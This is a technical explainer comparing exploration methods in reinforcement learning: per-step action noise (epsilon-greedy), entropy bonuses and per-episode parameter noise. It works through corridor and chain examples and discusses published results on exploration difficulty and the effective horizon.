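# Exploring by varying the policy versus varying single actions in reinforcement learning

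## Where an agent can put its randomness

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for how they went, without being shown the right answers. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Atari games and Go better than strong human players, to control robots, and more recently to train language models on long chains of reasoning.

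Because the agent gathers its own data, it never learns about options it doesn't try. Designers therefore make it act partly at random while it learns. They can randomise each action separately, or they can randomise the policy, which is the rule that chooses the actions. In the second case, they alter the policy once before the game begins, and the agent follows the altered policy for the whole game. The two methods give the agent quite different data to learn from, especially when a reward depends on many moves in a row.

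### States, actions and returns

At step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ (such as a board position or a screen image), chooses an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, such as one game. The horizon is the number of steps in an episode, but the word is also used for the number of steps over which an action's consequences count.

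The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards. Usually a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. By the same calculation, a reward of 1 after 500 steps counts for less than 0.007, so the agent has almost no reason to work towards it.

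A policy, written $\pi$, maps what the agent sees to an action or to probabilities over actions, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. In most current systems, a neural network computes the policy. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$.

The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. The agent has to estimate these values, and the greedy action in a state is the one with the highest current estimate.

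### Learning values and learning policies

One family of methods learns action values and reads the policy off them. The best-known member is DQN, the deep Q-network, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained on seven Atari games. Their network takes in the last four screen images and puts out one estimated value for each possible action. As the agent plays, it stores every step (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory that holds the most recent million frames. After each step it picks 32 stored steps at random and adjusts the weights so that $Q(s,a)$ moves towards the target

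$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

the reward it actually received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Value spreads backwards this way. If three states lie in a row with a reward of 1 at the end, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the last state comes to be worth 1, then the middle one 0.9, then the first 0.81. In the worked example in *Reinforcement Learning* this takes one episode per state. None of it starts until the agent has reached the reward once.

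Policy-gradient methods skip the values and adjust the policy directly. The simplest, REINFORCE, dates from a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. The agent plays an episode, computes the return $G_t$ that followed each of its actions, and (leaving out discounting) updates

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t).$$

The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action more probable, $G_t$ scales the update, and $\eta$ is the step size. For example, suppose an agent has two actions in a single state, and its weights are one preference score per action, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Both actions start at probability 0.50. The agent tries the left action and gets a return of 1. With $\eta = 1$, the left score rises by 0.5 and the right score falls by 0.5, so the probability of going left rises to 0.73. A mediocre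 positive return would also have raised it, so practical versions subtract a baseline from $G_t$, typically the return the agent expected from that state. Trying an action then makes it more probable only if the return was better than expected.

The two families differ in which data they can learn from. An on-policy method, such as REINFORCE, learns about the policy that is producing the data. Once its weights change, old episodes come from a policy the agent no longer follows. An off-policy method can learn about one policy from data that another produced. The DQN target uses the maximum value over next actions, regardless of which action the agent took, so the network learns about the greedy policy while the agent follows a more random one. As Mnih and colleagues point out, learning from stored experience has to be off-policy, because older weights generated that experience. The distinction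 comes up again for every exploration method, since exploring changes the policy that produces the data.

### Why the agent has to try things it does not think best

*Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues, 2017) uses a small game that Ian Osband and colleagues designed. The board is a row of $N$ squares, and the agent starts on the second square and can move left or right. The leftmost square gives a reward of 0.001 and the rightmost gives a reward of 1.

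Suppose all the estimated values start at zero and the agent happens to step left first. The value of going left is now slightly above zero and the value of going right is still zero, so from then on the greedy action is left. The agent will collect its thousandth of a point forever unless something other than its estimates sends it right. A single step to the right will not correct it, because that step gives no reward. With 20 squares, the agent needs 18 steps to the right, and it learns that the first was a good one only after it has taken the other 17.

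Commercial video games have the same structure on a larger scale. Mnih and colleagues note that the result of an action may arrive thousands of steps later. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) did much better than earlier learning methods on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are very rare. They started the agent from positions that human players had reached. Starting there spares the agent the search, but it helps only in games that people have already played well.

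### Epsilon-greedy, the entropy bonus and parameter noise

Epsilon-greedy is the oldest and simplest of the common rules. At each step the agent takes the greedy action, except that with probability $\epsilon$ it picks an action uniformly at random. The random pick can land on the greedy action too, so with $|A|$ actions available

$$\pi_\epsilon(a|s) = \begin{cases} 1-\epsilon+\epsilon/|A| & \text{if } a \text{ is greedy} \\ \epsilon/|A| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

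An $\epsilon$-greedy agent with four actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$ picks the greedy action with probability 0.925 and each of the others with probability 0.025. The gap between the estimated values doesn't affect these probabilities. In a two-action table in *Reinforcement Learning*, the better action has a 95% chance of being picked whether the estimates are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9. Mnih and colleagues lowered $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it there. The draws at each step are independent, so a particular run of non-greedy moves is less likely the longer it is.

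An entropy bonus suits agents that learn a policy directly and already choose actions by sampling from $\pi_\theta(a|s)$. Training tends to push these probabilities towards 0 and 1, and an agent whose policy has become nearly certain has stopped exploring. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H(\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\log \pi_\theta(a|s).$$

For two actions it is 0.69 at 50/50, 0.33 at 90/10 and 0.06 at 99/1. The designer adds it to the objective with a coefficient $\beta$, so that training maximises

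$$J(\theta) + \beta H(\pi_\theta),$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $H(\pi_\theta)$ averages the entropy over the states the agent visits. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the paper that introduced the algorithm A3C, did this by adding $\beta\nabla_\theta H$ to the policy gradient at each step, and found that it discouraged the agent from settling too early on a poor deterministic policy. The idea is older than A3C, as *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. The bonus draws no random numbers of its own. It changes what training rewards, and the agent goes on sampling a fresh action at every step, as it would have done anyway.

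Parameter noise leaves the choice of action alone and disturbs the weights. At the start of an episode the agent draws

$$\tilde\theta = \theta + z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

that is, it adds an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each weight. It then plays the whole episode with the perturbed policy $\pi_{\tilde\theta}$ and draws again for the next one. Plappert and colleagues compare this with the usual practice in robot control, which is to compute an action and add Gaussian noise to it. An agent with noisy actions that comes back to the same state will almost certainly do something different there. An agent with noisy weights will do the same thing again, because in its perturbed policy the action depends only on the state. How large $\sigma$ should be is a separate difficulty, which they handle by watching how far the perturbed actions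 stray from the unperturbed ones.

| Rule | What is random | When the agent draws | Returning to a state within an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | The action, with probability $\epsilon$ | Every step | May act differently |
| Entropy bonus | The action, from a policy that training keeps spread out | Every step | May act differently |
| Parameter noise | The weights | Once per episode | Acts the same, if the policy is deterministic |

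The table doesn't show that parameter noise differs from epsilon-greedy in both what the agent perturbs and how long the perturbation lasts. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) classifies methods on each difference separately and explains the usual pairings. Action noise mostly changes from step to step, because adding one constant push to every action for a whole episode would try out very few kinds of behaviour. Parameter noise mostly lasts an episode, because a single weight may matter only in some states, so the agent has to visit many states before it can judge a change to that weight. These pairings are conventions, and the survey also lists action noise that persists over many steps and parameter noise that drifts during an episode. When parameter noise beats epsilon-greedy in an experiment, the experiment alone may therefore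 not reveal which difference was responsible. Designers also combine the two methods. In their Atari experiments, Plappert and colleagues kept epsilon-greedy running at $\epsilon = 0.01$ on top of the parameter noise, in case a perturbed policy got stuck.

### Parameter space and policy space

Parameter noise makes random changes to weights, and what the designer wants is varied behaviour. Parameter space is the set of all possible weight settings. Policy space is the set of policies those settings can produce. (The "policy-space response oracles" of game theory are a different idea, a way of building up a pool of strategies for a multi-player game by repeatedly adding a best response to the strategies already in it.)

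A policy with one weight shows that a small change in parameters can change behavior more than a large one. An agent stands on a square numbered $x = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ and steps right if $wx > 0$ and left otherwise. The weights $w = 2$ and $w = 5$ give the same policy, while $w = 0.05$ and $w = -0.05$, which are much closer together, give opposite actions on every square. At $w = 2$, parameter noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ changes the policy only if the draw falls at least 20 standard deviations below zero, which practically never happens. At $w = 0.05$, half a standard deviation is enough, so the same noise makes the agent walk left for the whole episode about 31% of the time.

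This example also has only two policies, always right and always left, however many values $w$ can take. An agent that should go right and then turn back cannot discover this through weight noise, whereas epsilon-greedy will occasionally try it by chance. Amin and colleagues note, however, that an agent could never learn to repeat a behaviour its policy cannot represent, so an action-noise agent that tries one collects experience it cannot use.

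Changing a large network's weights does not always change its behaviour. Plappert and colleagues give the example of a DQN in which noise in the weights adds the same constant to every action's value, leaving the greedy action the same everywhere. Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues argue in *From Parameters to Behaviors* (2025) that this sort of redundancy is normal in policy networks. In simulated control tasks, they compressed the weights of standard networks by up to five orders of magnitude and kept most of the range of behaviour. They also warn that weights drawn uniformly at random tend to give policies that act much alike and often explore little. To get a varied collection, they generated many candidates and kept only the small fraction whose actions differed most from their neighbours'.

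In trained language models too, the size of a weight change can be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared the weights of two endpoints of reinforcement learning on code-writing tasks and found the differences spread almost evenly over the network's 64 layers. In hybrids that combined layers from both endpoints, the first 16 and last 16 layers made almost no difference to behaviour, and the middle 32 accounted for the whole shift. Random noise might act differently from these trained differences, but the result is a reason to doubt that noise of equal size has an equal effect in every layer.

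At the other extreme, a small change to an agent's weights can change its actions in many states. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that when DQN-style agents trained on Atari games, a single weight update, computed from a small batch of stored steps, changed the greedy action in roughly 10% of all states. They had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of the inventors of DQN, how many updates a 10% change would take, and the median guess was 1,000.

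Part of the exploration credited to epsilon-greedy in DQN comes from accidental changes in the policy. "The Phenomenon of Policy Churn" tested a version of DQN that updates its weights every 16 frames, so even its greedy policy is never the same for long. With $\epsilon$ set to zero after the first 2% of training, the agent still learned well on many games. When it also had to act with an old copy of the network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed on most of them. A comparison of epsilon-greedy with parameter noise in a deep network therefore has some policy variation on both sides.

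## Epsilon-greedy over long episodes

An agent stands in the middle of a corridor. Each end is 10 cells away, and a prize lies at one of them, but the agent does not know which. An episode lasts 10 steps, and at each step the agent moves one cell left or right. The prize is the only reward, so the agent learns nothing useful until it walks all the way to the correct end.

If the agent tosses a fair coin at every step, it reaches the prize only if all 10 tosses point towards it. This has probability $(1/2)^{10} = 1/1024$, so the agent needs 1,024 episodes on average to find the prize once. About two-thirds of episodes end within two cells of the start. If the agent instead tosses the coin once, at the start of the episode, and walks in that direction throughout, it finds the prize in half of its episodes and needs 2 on average. If both the distance and the episode length grow to 20 steps,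 the average number of episodes needed rises to more than a million with a toss at every step, but stays at 2 with a single toss.

Epsilon-greedy can do better or much worse than a coin toss, depending on how the program breaks ties. Before the agent finds the prize, all its estimated values are zero. If the program chooses at random among tied actions, epsilon-greedy is a coin toss at every step, whatever $\epsilon$ is. If it always takes the first action, say left, then at $\epsilon = 0.1$ the agent goes left with probability 0.95 at each step. It reaches the left end in 60% of episodes and the right end in about one in 10 trillion episodes.

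### The probability of a run

That last figure is a case of a general formula. At each step epsilon-greedy picks a given non-greedy action with probability $\epsilon/|A|$, so the probability of $L$ particular non-greedy actions in a row is

$$P(\text{run of } L) = \left(\frac{\epsilon}{|A|}\right)^L.$$

With 4 actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $L = 5$, this is $0.025^5$, or about 1 in 100 million. An agent that acts completely at random ($\epsilon = 1$) produces the same run once in 1,024 attempts. Designers lower $\epsilon$ to 0.1 so that the agent can use what it has learned, but this makes the run 100,000 times rarer.

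Osband, Van Roy and Wen (2014), in *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, used similar reasoning to put a lower bound on learning time. Their task is a chain of $N$ states. The agent starts at the left end, the only reward is a 1 at the right end, and an episode lasts $N-1$ steps, just long enough to get there. A move left always works, but a move right works with probability $1 - 1/N$ and otherwise takes the agent left. Until the agent has seen the reward, all its value estimates are zero, so epsilon-greedy with random tie-breaking chooses actions uniformly at random. So does Boltzmann exploration, which gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities. Each episode then reaches the reward with probability $p^* \, 2^{-(N-1)}$, where $p^* = (1-1/N)^{N-1}$ is the probability that $N-1$ moves right all work.

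Osband and colleagues measure regret, the total return the agent loses compared with playing optimally from the start. Each episode before the first success adds $p^*$ to the regret on average, and there are about $2^{N-1}/p^*$ such episodes, so the regret is about $2^{N-1}$, which grows exponentially with the length of the chain. With 20 states, $p^*$ is 0.38, and the agent needs about 1.4 million episodes to see the reward once, for a regret of about 524,000. The result holds however the agent represents its values, and they state that a similar one holds for policy-gradient methods.

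*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a later version, the "deep-sea" task, which penalizes moves towards the goal. The agent starts at the top left of an $N \times N$ grid and moves down one row at every step, going either left or right. A chest at the bottom right holds either a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, and each step right along the diagonal towards it gives a reward of $-0.01/N$. Uniformly random moves reach the chest on average once in $2^N$ episodes, which for $N = 50$ is about $10^{15}$. (Osband and colleagues write "over a quintillion", which is a thousand times too many.) An epsilon-greedy agent soon learns that stepping right is penalized, so its greedy action is left, and its chance of reaching the chest falls to about $(\epsilon/2)^N$ per episode. By contrast, an agent that goes right whenever it knows which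 action does so will open the chest within $N$ episodes, and a later section describes algorithms that come close to this.

### What random moves cost an agent that already plays well

Long episodes cause a second difficulty, which calls for a smaller $\epsilon$. Suppose a game lasts 1,000 steps and any wrong move loses. An agent that plays perfectly except for a 1% chance of a random error at each step finishes without an error with probability $0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$. It almost never reaches the end of the game, so it has little chance to learn how to play that part.

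In most games, only some errors are fatal. If only 50 of the 1,000 steps are dangerous, the same agent survives 61% of the time. Survival depends heavily on how many steps are dangerous, which varies greatly between games. In the game where every error is fatal, an even chance of finishing requires an error rate of about 0.07% per step. With four actions, each non-greedy action then has a probability of 0.00023, and a specific sequence of two non-greedy actions at a given point occurs about once in 19 million attempts. No single value of $\epsilon$ lets the agent both survive the episode and try such sequences often.

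Epsilon-greedy also keeps giving up reward to explore after it has stopped learning anything. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ with four actions, an agent makes about 75 non-greedy moves in 1,000 steps, whether it has tried those moves once or a million times. Osband and colleagues criticize all rules that randomly perturb the greedy choice, which they call dithering, for never ruling out actions that the data have already shown to be bad.

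### Testing the assumptions

The exponential argument assumes that the agent's estimates give it no guidance before the first big reward, that there are no rewards along the way, that the agent cannot recover from a wrong move, and that $\epsilon$ is its only source of variety. All four assumptions hold in the corridor (with random tie-breaking), but each can fail in a real task.

The lack of guidance is the assumption that critics most often have reason to reject. An agent halfway through training on a video game usually has a greedy policy that already covers most of the route, and it needs to change only a few moves. In the run formula the exponent is the number of non-greedy actions, so a long horizon does no harm by itself. It does some harm indirectly, because the agent must also avoid straying elsewhere. If a route of $T$ steps needs $L$ particular non-greedy actions and greedy ones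 everywhere else, its probability is

$$\left(\frac{\epsilon}{|A|}\right)^L \left(1 - \epsilon + \frac{\epsilon}{|A|}\right)^{T-L}.$$

For a route of 100 steps with four actions and two deviations, this gives a success probability of about 1 in 3.3 million per episode at $\epsilon = 0.1$. Uniformly random play would find the route about once in $10^{60}$ episodes. Lowering $\epsilon$ to 0.01 makes success ten times likelier, about 1 in 330,000, because the agent now takes the greedy action on all the other 98 steps almost half the time. Setting the derivative to zero shows that success is most likely when the agent makes, on average, as many non-greedy moves per episode as the route requires. A fast simulator can run this many episodes, and fewer are needed if more than one route will do.

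Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, turned the objection into a theorem. They start from the observation that an agent does not have to discover the best policy in order to improve. It only has to discover a better one that lies near its current greedy policy. Their measure, the myopic exploration gap, is roughly

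$$\alpha = \max_{\pi'} \frac{\text{return of } \pi' - \text{return of the greedy policy}}{\sqrt{c}},$$

where $c$ is how many times more often $\pi'$, or the greedy policy itself, visits some state and action than the exploring agent does. An improvement counts for a lot if it is large and if exploration often stumbles on it. The number of episodes the agent spends with a poor greedy policy grows at most as $1/\alpha^2$, multiplied by terms for the episode length and the complexity of the value estimates.

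In the corridor, if the greedy policy goes left and the prize lies on the right, the improvement is worth 1. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the exploring agent reaches the prize with probability $0.05^{10}$, so $c$ and $1/\alpha^2$ are both about $10^{13}$, which agrees with the 10 trillion episodes calculated above. For episodes of length $H$, Dann and colleagues prove that the gap is never smaller than about $(\epsilon/|A|)^{H/2}$ times the shortfall in return, and that it can be that small. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, which shows that epsilon-greedy needs a number of episodes proportional to $1/\alpha^2$ on some tasks.

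Frequent rewards help epsilon-greedy only if they lead toward the goal, and the same theory shows how much they can help. Dann and colleagues compare three versions of a grid world in which the agent has 13 steps, just enough to walk from start to goal. In the first, only the goal gives a reward. The second adds small rewards every $B$ steps along the shortest path. Any policy that is not yet optimal misses one of these rewards or the goal, and could reach it by changing at most $B$ actions, so the exponent falls from $H$ to $B$. With four actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a small reward every three steps, $1/\alpha^2$ falls from about $3 \times 10^{21}$ to at most 43 million. In the third version, the small rewards lead to the wrong corner. The agent quickly learns to follow them, and the goal is then as hard to find as if they weren't there.

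Misleading rewards can make epsilon-greedy worse than choosing actions at random. In the row of 20 squares from the previous section, the tiny reward soon makes left the greedy action. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the probability of making all 18 moves right is then $0.05^{18}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-24}$, while choosing each move by coin toss succeeds on average once in 262,144 attempts. Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, make the same point about "combination lock" tasks, in which greedy actions keep undoing the agent's progress.

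Their paper is mainly about whether the agent can recover from a wrong move. The corridor is hard for the coin-tossing agent because every episode ends after 10 steps and puts it back in the middle. If there were no deadline and the ends turned the agent round, a random walk from the middle would take about 300 steps on average to reach a given end. With the deadline, it takes 1,024 episodes, or 10,240 steps. At a distance of 100 cells, the walk takes about 30,000 steps without a deadline and practically never arrives with one.

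Liu and Brunskill study an agent that first acts at random and then switches to its greedy policy. They bound the time that random play needs to try every action in every state. The bound depends on the share of time that an endless random walk spends in its least-visited state, and on how narrow the worst bottleneck between parts of the task is. If neither property worsens faster than polynomially in the number of states and actions, the number of steps random play needs is also polynomial. The first property meets this condition if the task has what they call locally symmetric actions, meaning that for any two neighbouring states, as many actions lead from the first to the second as lead back, with the same probabilities. Most grid worlds have locally symmetric actions.

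Their counterexample is a chain in which one action moves a step right and the other returns to the start. A random walk spends a share of its time at the $i$th state that falls as $1/2^i$, so it needs on the order of $2^n$ steps to reach the end of a chain of $n$ moves. A policy that always moves right gets there in $n$ steps, so the distance to the goal alone does not determine how hard it is to explore. Liu and Brunskill liken the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge to this chain because the player often dies and returns to a starting point, and they argue that Pong resembles the symmetric case. Their Pong argument is only a sketch, which reduces the game to the angle at which the ball arrives and ignores the ball's speed and the edges of the screen.

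In deep networks, policy churn adds variety beyond what $\epsilon$ supplies, and the agent needs far less churn for exploration than DQN produces. Schaul and colleagues varied how often the agent received a fresh copy of the network to act with, and found that a copy about every 1,000 learning updates kept most of the exploration benefit. They also suggest that churn mostly swaps actions of nearly equal value. If so, it would be safer than epsilon-greedy in games with deadly actions, but less helpful to an agent that is stuck and needs to try something that looks bad.

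### How often random play is enough

These results show that easy and hard tasks both exist. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) investigates how many of the tasks researchers use are easy. The paper builds complete tables of the states, moves and rewards of 155 deterministic tasks: 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (a set of video games with computer-generated levels) and 33 grid worlds. It uses these tables to calculate exact action values for a policy that acts uniformly at random. In about two-thirds of the tasks, an agent that always takes the action with the highest of these values would play optimally.

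A change to the corridor helps explain why the results of random play can point to the best move. Suppose the agent receives, at the end of the episode, one point for every step it took to the right. If it goes right first and then moves at random, its expected score is $1 + 4.5 = 5.5$ points, compared with 4.5 if it goes left first. Twenty random episodes for each first move are enough to separate the two averages by about two standard errors, even though the reward comes only at the end. In the original corridor, going right first leads to the prize in 1 random episode out of 512, and going left first never does. Going right first still has the higher value, but the agent needs hundreds of episodes to detect the difference.

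The effective horizon puts a number on this difference. Laidlaw and colleagues define it through a simple algorithm that builds up a solution one step at a time. At each step the algorithm replays the actions it has already settled on, tries every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions, and finishes each episode at random. It does this $m$ times per sequence, averages the returns and keeps the first action of the best sequence. For an episode of $T$ steps this costs $T^2 |A|^k m$ steps of play, which equals $T^2 |A|^H$ if

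$$H = k + \log_{|A|} m.$$

The effective horizon is the smallest $H$ with which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time. In the original corridor, $k = 1$ and $m$ is about 512, so $H$ is about 10, the full length of the episode. When every good action is rewarded, or when the same rewards all come at the end, $H$ barely depends on the length of the episode. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, Laidlaw and colleagues calculate that $H$ is at most 10.2. A worst-case task of that size would take about $10^{25}$ steps. Their formula gives an upper bound of about 180 million steps. The learning algorithms they tried needed fewer than 1.5 million, so the bound is more than 100 times too high.

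They then trained DQN and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy) for five million steps on every task. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 tasks where acting greedily on the random policy's values is optimal, but in only 15 of the other 51. Across the tasks that PPO solved, the effective-horizon bound had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO took, and for DQN the correlation was 0.74. The worst-case formula, which depends only on the number of actions and the episode length, had correlations of only 0.24 and 0.15. PPO's and DQN's learning times have a correlation of 0.77 with each other, so the bound predicts each algorithm's learning time about as well as the other algorithm's learning time does. Laidlaw and colleagues also examined the myopic exploration gap and judged the bounds based on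 it impractical and often vacuous, meaning that the guaranteed number of episodes is too large to be informative.

The tasks in this study last between 10 and 200 steps, because the tables for longer ones would have been too large. The study is therefore weaker evidence about episodes of thousands of steps. The tasks also contain no chance events. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added a 25% chance at every step that the game repeats the previous action. Acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return in more than half of the tasks. They also wrote a learning algorithm that explores only by random play, fits a neural network to the results and looks a few steps ahead. It solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved. It solved none that both failed,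 which suggests that the standard algorithms fail on much the same tasks as random exploration does.

Researchers disagree about reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning. In potential-based shaping, the added rewards cancel out over an episode, so they don't change how policies compare. Dann and colleagues point out that the gap they define also stays the same when the agent keeps a separate value for every state and action, and conclude that shaping does not make epsilon-greedy explore any better. They attribute its practical benefits to the agent's initial estimates, which the added rewards can make too high or too low. Laidlaw and colleagues tested 77 shaped versions of their grid worlds and found that shaping changed how long PPO and DQN took to learn, and that the effective horizon captured the change.

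Initial estimates affect exploration. If an agent's estimates start too high, each action it tries returns less than estimated, so that action's estimate falls and the greedy choice moves to an untried one. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) used a related effect in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*. They trained PPO and a variant of DQN to adjust a genetic algorithm, a search method that mutates and recombines candidate solutions, while it was running. Both did worse as the problem grew, which they attributed mainly to too little exploration. Shifting all the rewards by an amount calculated from the rewards seen so far improved the DQN variant's exploration, and it then matched a policy that theorists had derived by hand.

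### Why people go on using it

Epsilon-greedy takes a few lines of code and works with any agent that has a greedy action. Amin and colleagues note that it needs no record of which states the agent has visited. Its one setting, $\epsilon$, means the same thing in every task. At $\epsilon = 0.01$ the agent picks a random action in 1% of its steps, whether a game's rewards are single points or thousands. The temperature in Boltzmann exploration, which controls how strongly the agent favours high-valued actions, has to suit the scale of the rewards, and Amin and colleagues describe choosing it as "not straightforward".

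Epsilon-greedy also tries every action eventually. On each visit to a state, every action has a probability of at least $\epsilon/|A|$, so with four actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the chance that a given action is still untried after 200 visits is below 1%. This protects against early mistakes in the estimates as long as the agent keeps returning to the state. It helps little in states the agent rarely reaches, since in the corridor, trying every action in every state can take 10 trillion episodes. On a physical robot, some of the random actions may be unsafe.

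Dann and colleagues observe that, with large neural networks, the known methods with strong worst-case guarantees require either solving a difficult optimisation problem or sampling from a distribution that has no simple form, while an epsilon-greedy agent only has to fit its value estimates to past data. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, cite studies in which epsilon-greedy beat some more sophisticated methods when they were compared on a broad range of tasks. They see its main weakness as the fact that its random choices do not persist from one step to the next, so they propose repeating a random action for several steps.

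## What an entropy bonus does and does not explore

Epsilon-greedy explores all non-greedy actions equally often, whereas an entropy bonus favours those with higher estimated values. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions whose estimated values differ by $\Delta$, and training maximises the expected return plus $\beta$ times the entropy. The best policy then takes the higher-valued action $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.05$ and a gap of 0.1, the lower-valued action gets 12% of the choices. With a gap of 0.5, it gets about 1 in 22,000.

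The bonus therefore keeps the agent trying actions whose estimated values are close to the best, and almost stops it trying the rest. This suits an agent whose early estimates are slightly wrong. It is less clear that the bonus helps an agent find something it knows nothing about yet, partly because "entropy regularisation" refers to two different methods.

### Two methods under one name

A3C uses a one-step bonus. In every state the agent visits, training pushes the action probabilities towards an even spread, and the push has no effect on the credit that earlier actions receive. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning uses the same push but also counts entropy as part of the return, as if it were a reward. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, set the two gradients side by side. Leaving out discounting, and writing $H_t$ for the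 entropy of the policy in state $s_t$, the one-step version is

$$\sum_t \Big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t) \sum_{k \ge t} r_k + \beta \nabla_\theta H_t \Big]$$

and the maximum-entropy version is

$$\sum_t \Big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t) \Big( \sum_{k \ge t} r_k + \beta \sum_{k > t} H_k \Big) + \beta \nabla_\theta H_t \Big].$$

They differ only in the sum of later entropies. It gives an action credit for leading to states where the policy is still undecided.

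For example, an agent stands in a hall with two doors. The left door ends the episode. The right door leads to a room with four more doors, all of which end the episode. There is no reward anywhere. The one-step bonus makes the agent choose evenly in the hall and evenly in the room, so it leaves by the left door half the time and by each of the four far doors an eighth of the time. With entropy in the return, going right earns an extra $\beta \ln 4 = 1.39\beta$ and going left earns nothing extra. Training raises the probability of going right to 80%, which makes all five routes equally likely.

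If the room were 20 steps further away, the policy's entropy there would still add to the value of earlier states, but discounted for the extra steps. Training would pass that value back one state at a time, as DQN does with rewards.

*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the best-known algorithm of this kind, gives two reasons for the objective. It encourages the agent to explore widely while giving up on clearly unpromising options, and it lets the agent keep several near-optimal ways of acting. The algorithm trains one network to act and another to estimate action values, and includes entropy in the training of both.

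High entropy in a state can mean that the agent has learned little about it or that the choice there makes no difference. In the example, the four far doors are equivalent, so the policy in that room stays evenly spread even after a million visits, and the agent still chooses the room 80% of the time.

### What it costs to count future entropy

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, demonstrate a side effect of the entropy bonus with a chain of five squares. The agent starts at the left end and receives a penalty of 0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode stops. Its action is a number between −1 and 1, and a uniform distribution over that range has an entropy of 0.69. At $\beta = 0.2$, the bonus therefore adds 0.14 per step to the untrained agent's reward, which outweighs the penalty, so the agent gets a higher return by never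 finishing. With $\beta$ fixed, soft actor-critic made hardly any progress, while a version that removed entropy from the return but kept the one-step push toward higher entropy learned the task well.

The same thing happened with a simulated two-legged robot. Partway through training, it learned to do the splits and stay on the ground, collecting the entropy bonus until the time limit. It took a long time to stop doing this, even after $\beta$ had become very small.

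Including entropy in the return also makes it harder for the agent to use what it has already learned. In the corridor from the previous section, the prize is worth 1 and the agent now knows which end it is at. With entropy in the return, the best policy gives each sequence of moves a probability proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the sequence's reward. Only 1 of the 1,024 sequences reaches the prize, so its probability is $e^{1/\beta}/(e^{1/\beta} + 1023)$. The one-step policy can be calculated by working backwards from the last step. The table gives the probability of reaching the prize under each policy.

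| $\beta$ | 10 steps, one-step bonus | 10 steps, entropy in the return | 20 steps, one-step bonus | 20 steps, entropy in the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 13% | 82% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | over 99% | 96% | over 99% | 2% |

The agent receives the prize once but collects entropy at every step, so the largest workable $\beta$ shrinks as the episode gets longer. This affects the one-step bonus much less because that bonus doesn't reward an action for the entropy available in later steps.

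Experiments have not shown a consistent advantage for counting future entropy. On Atari games, Schulman and colleagues found that counting future entropy did as well as the one-step bonus or slightly better, even though they had tuned the settings for the one-step version. In simulated control tasks, Yu and colleagues found that removing entropy from the return made little difference on four standard locomotion tasks but helped a great deal on two of four robot-arm tasks and three of eight others.

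Some of the gains from entropy may not come from exploration. In a DQN experiment, Schulman and colleagues compared an entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from equal action probabilities. The two differ only by a constant per step, yet the bonus did a little better than standard DQN and the penalty did worse. They suggest that the constant helped by rewarding longer episodes.

### Entropy is not coverage

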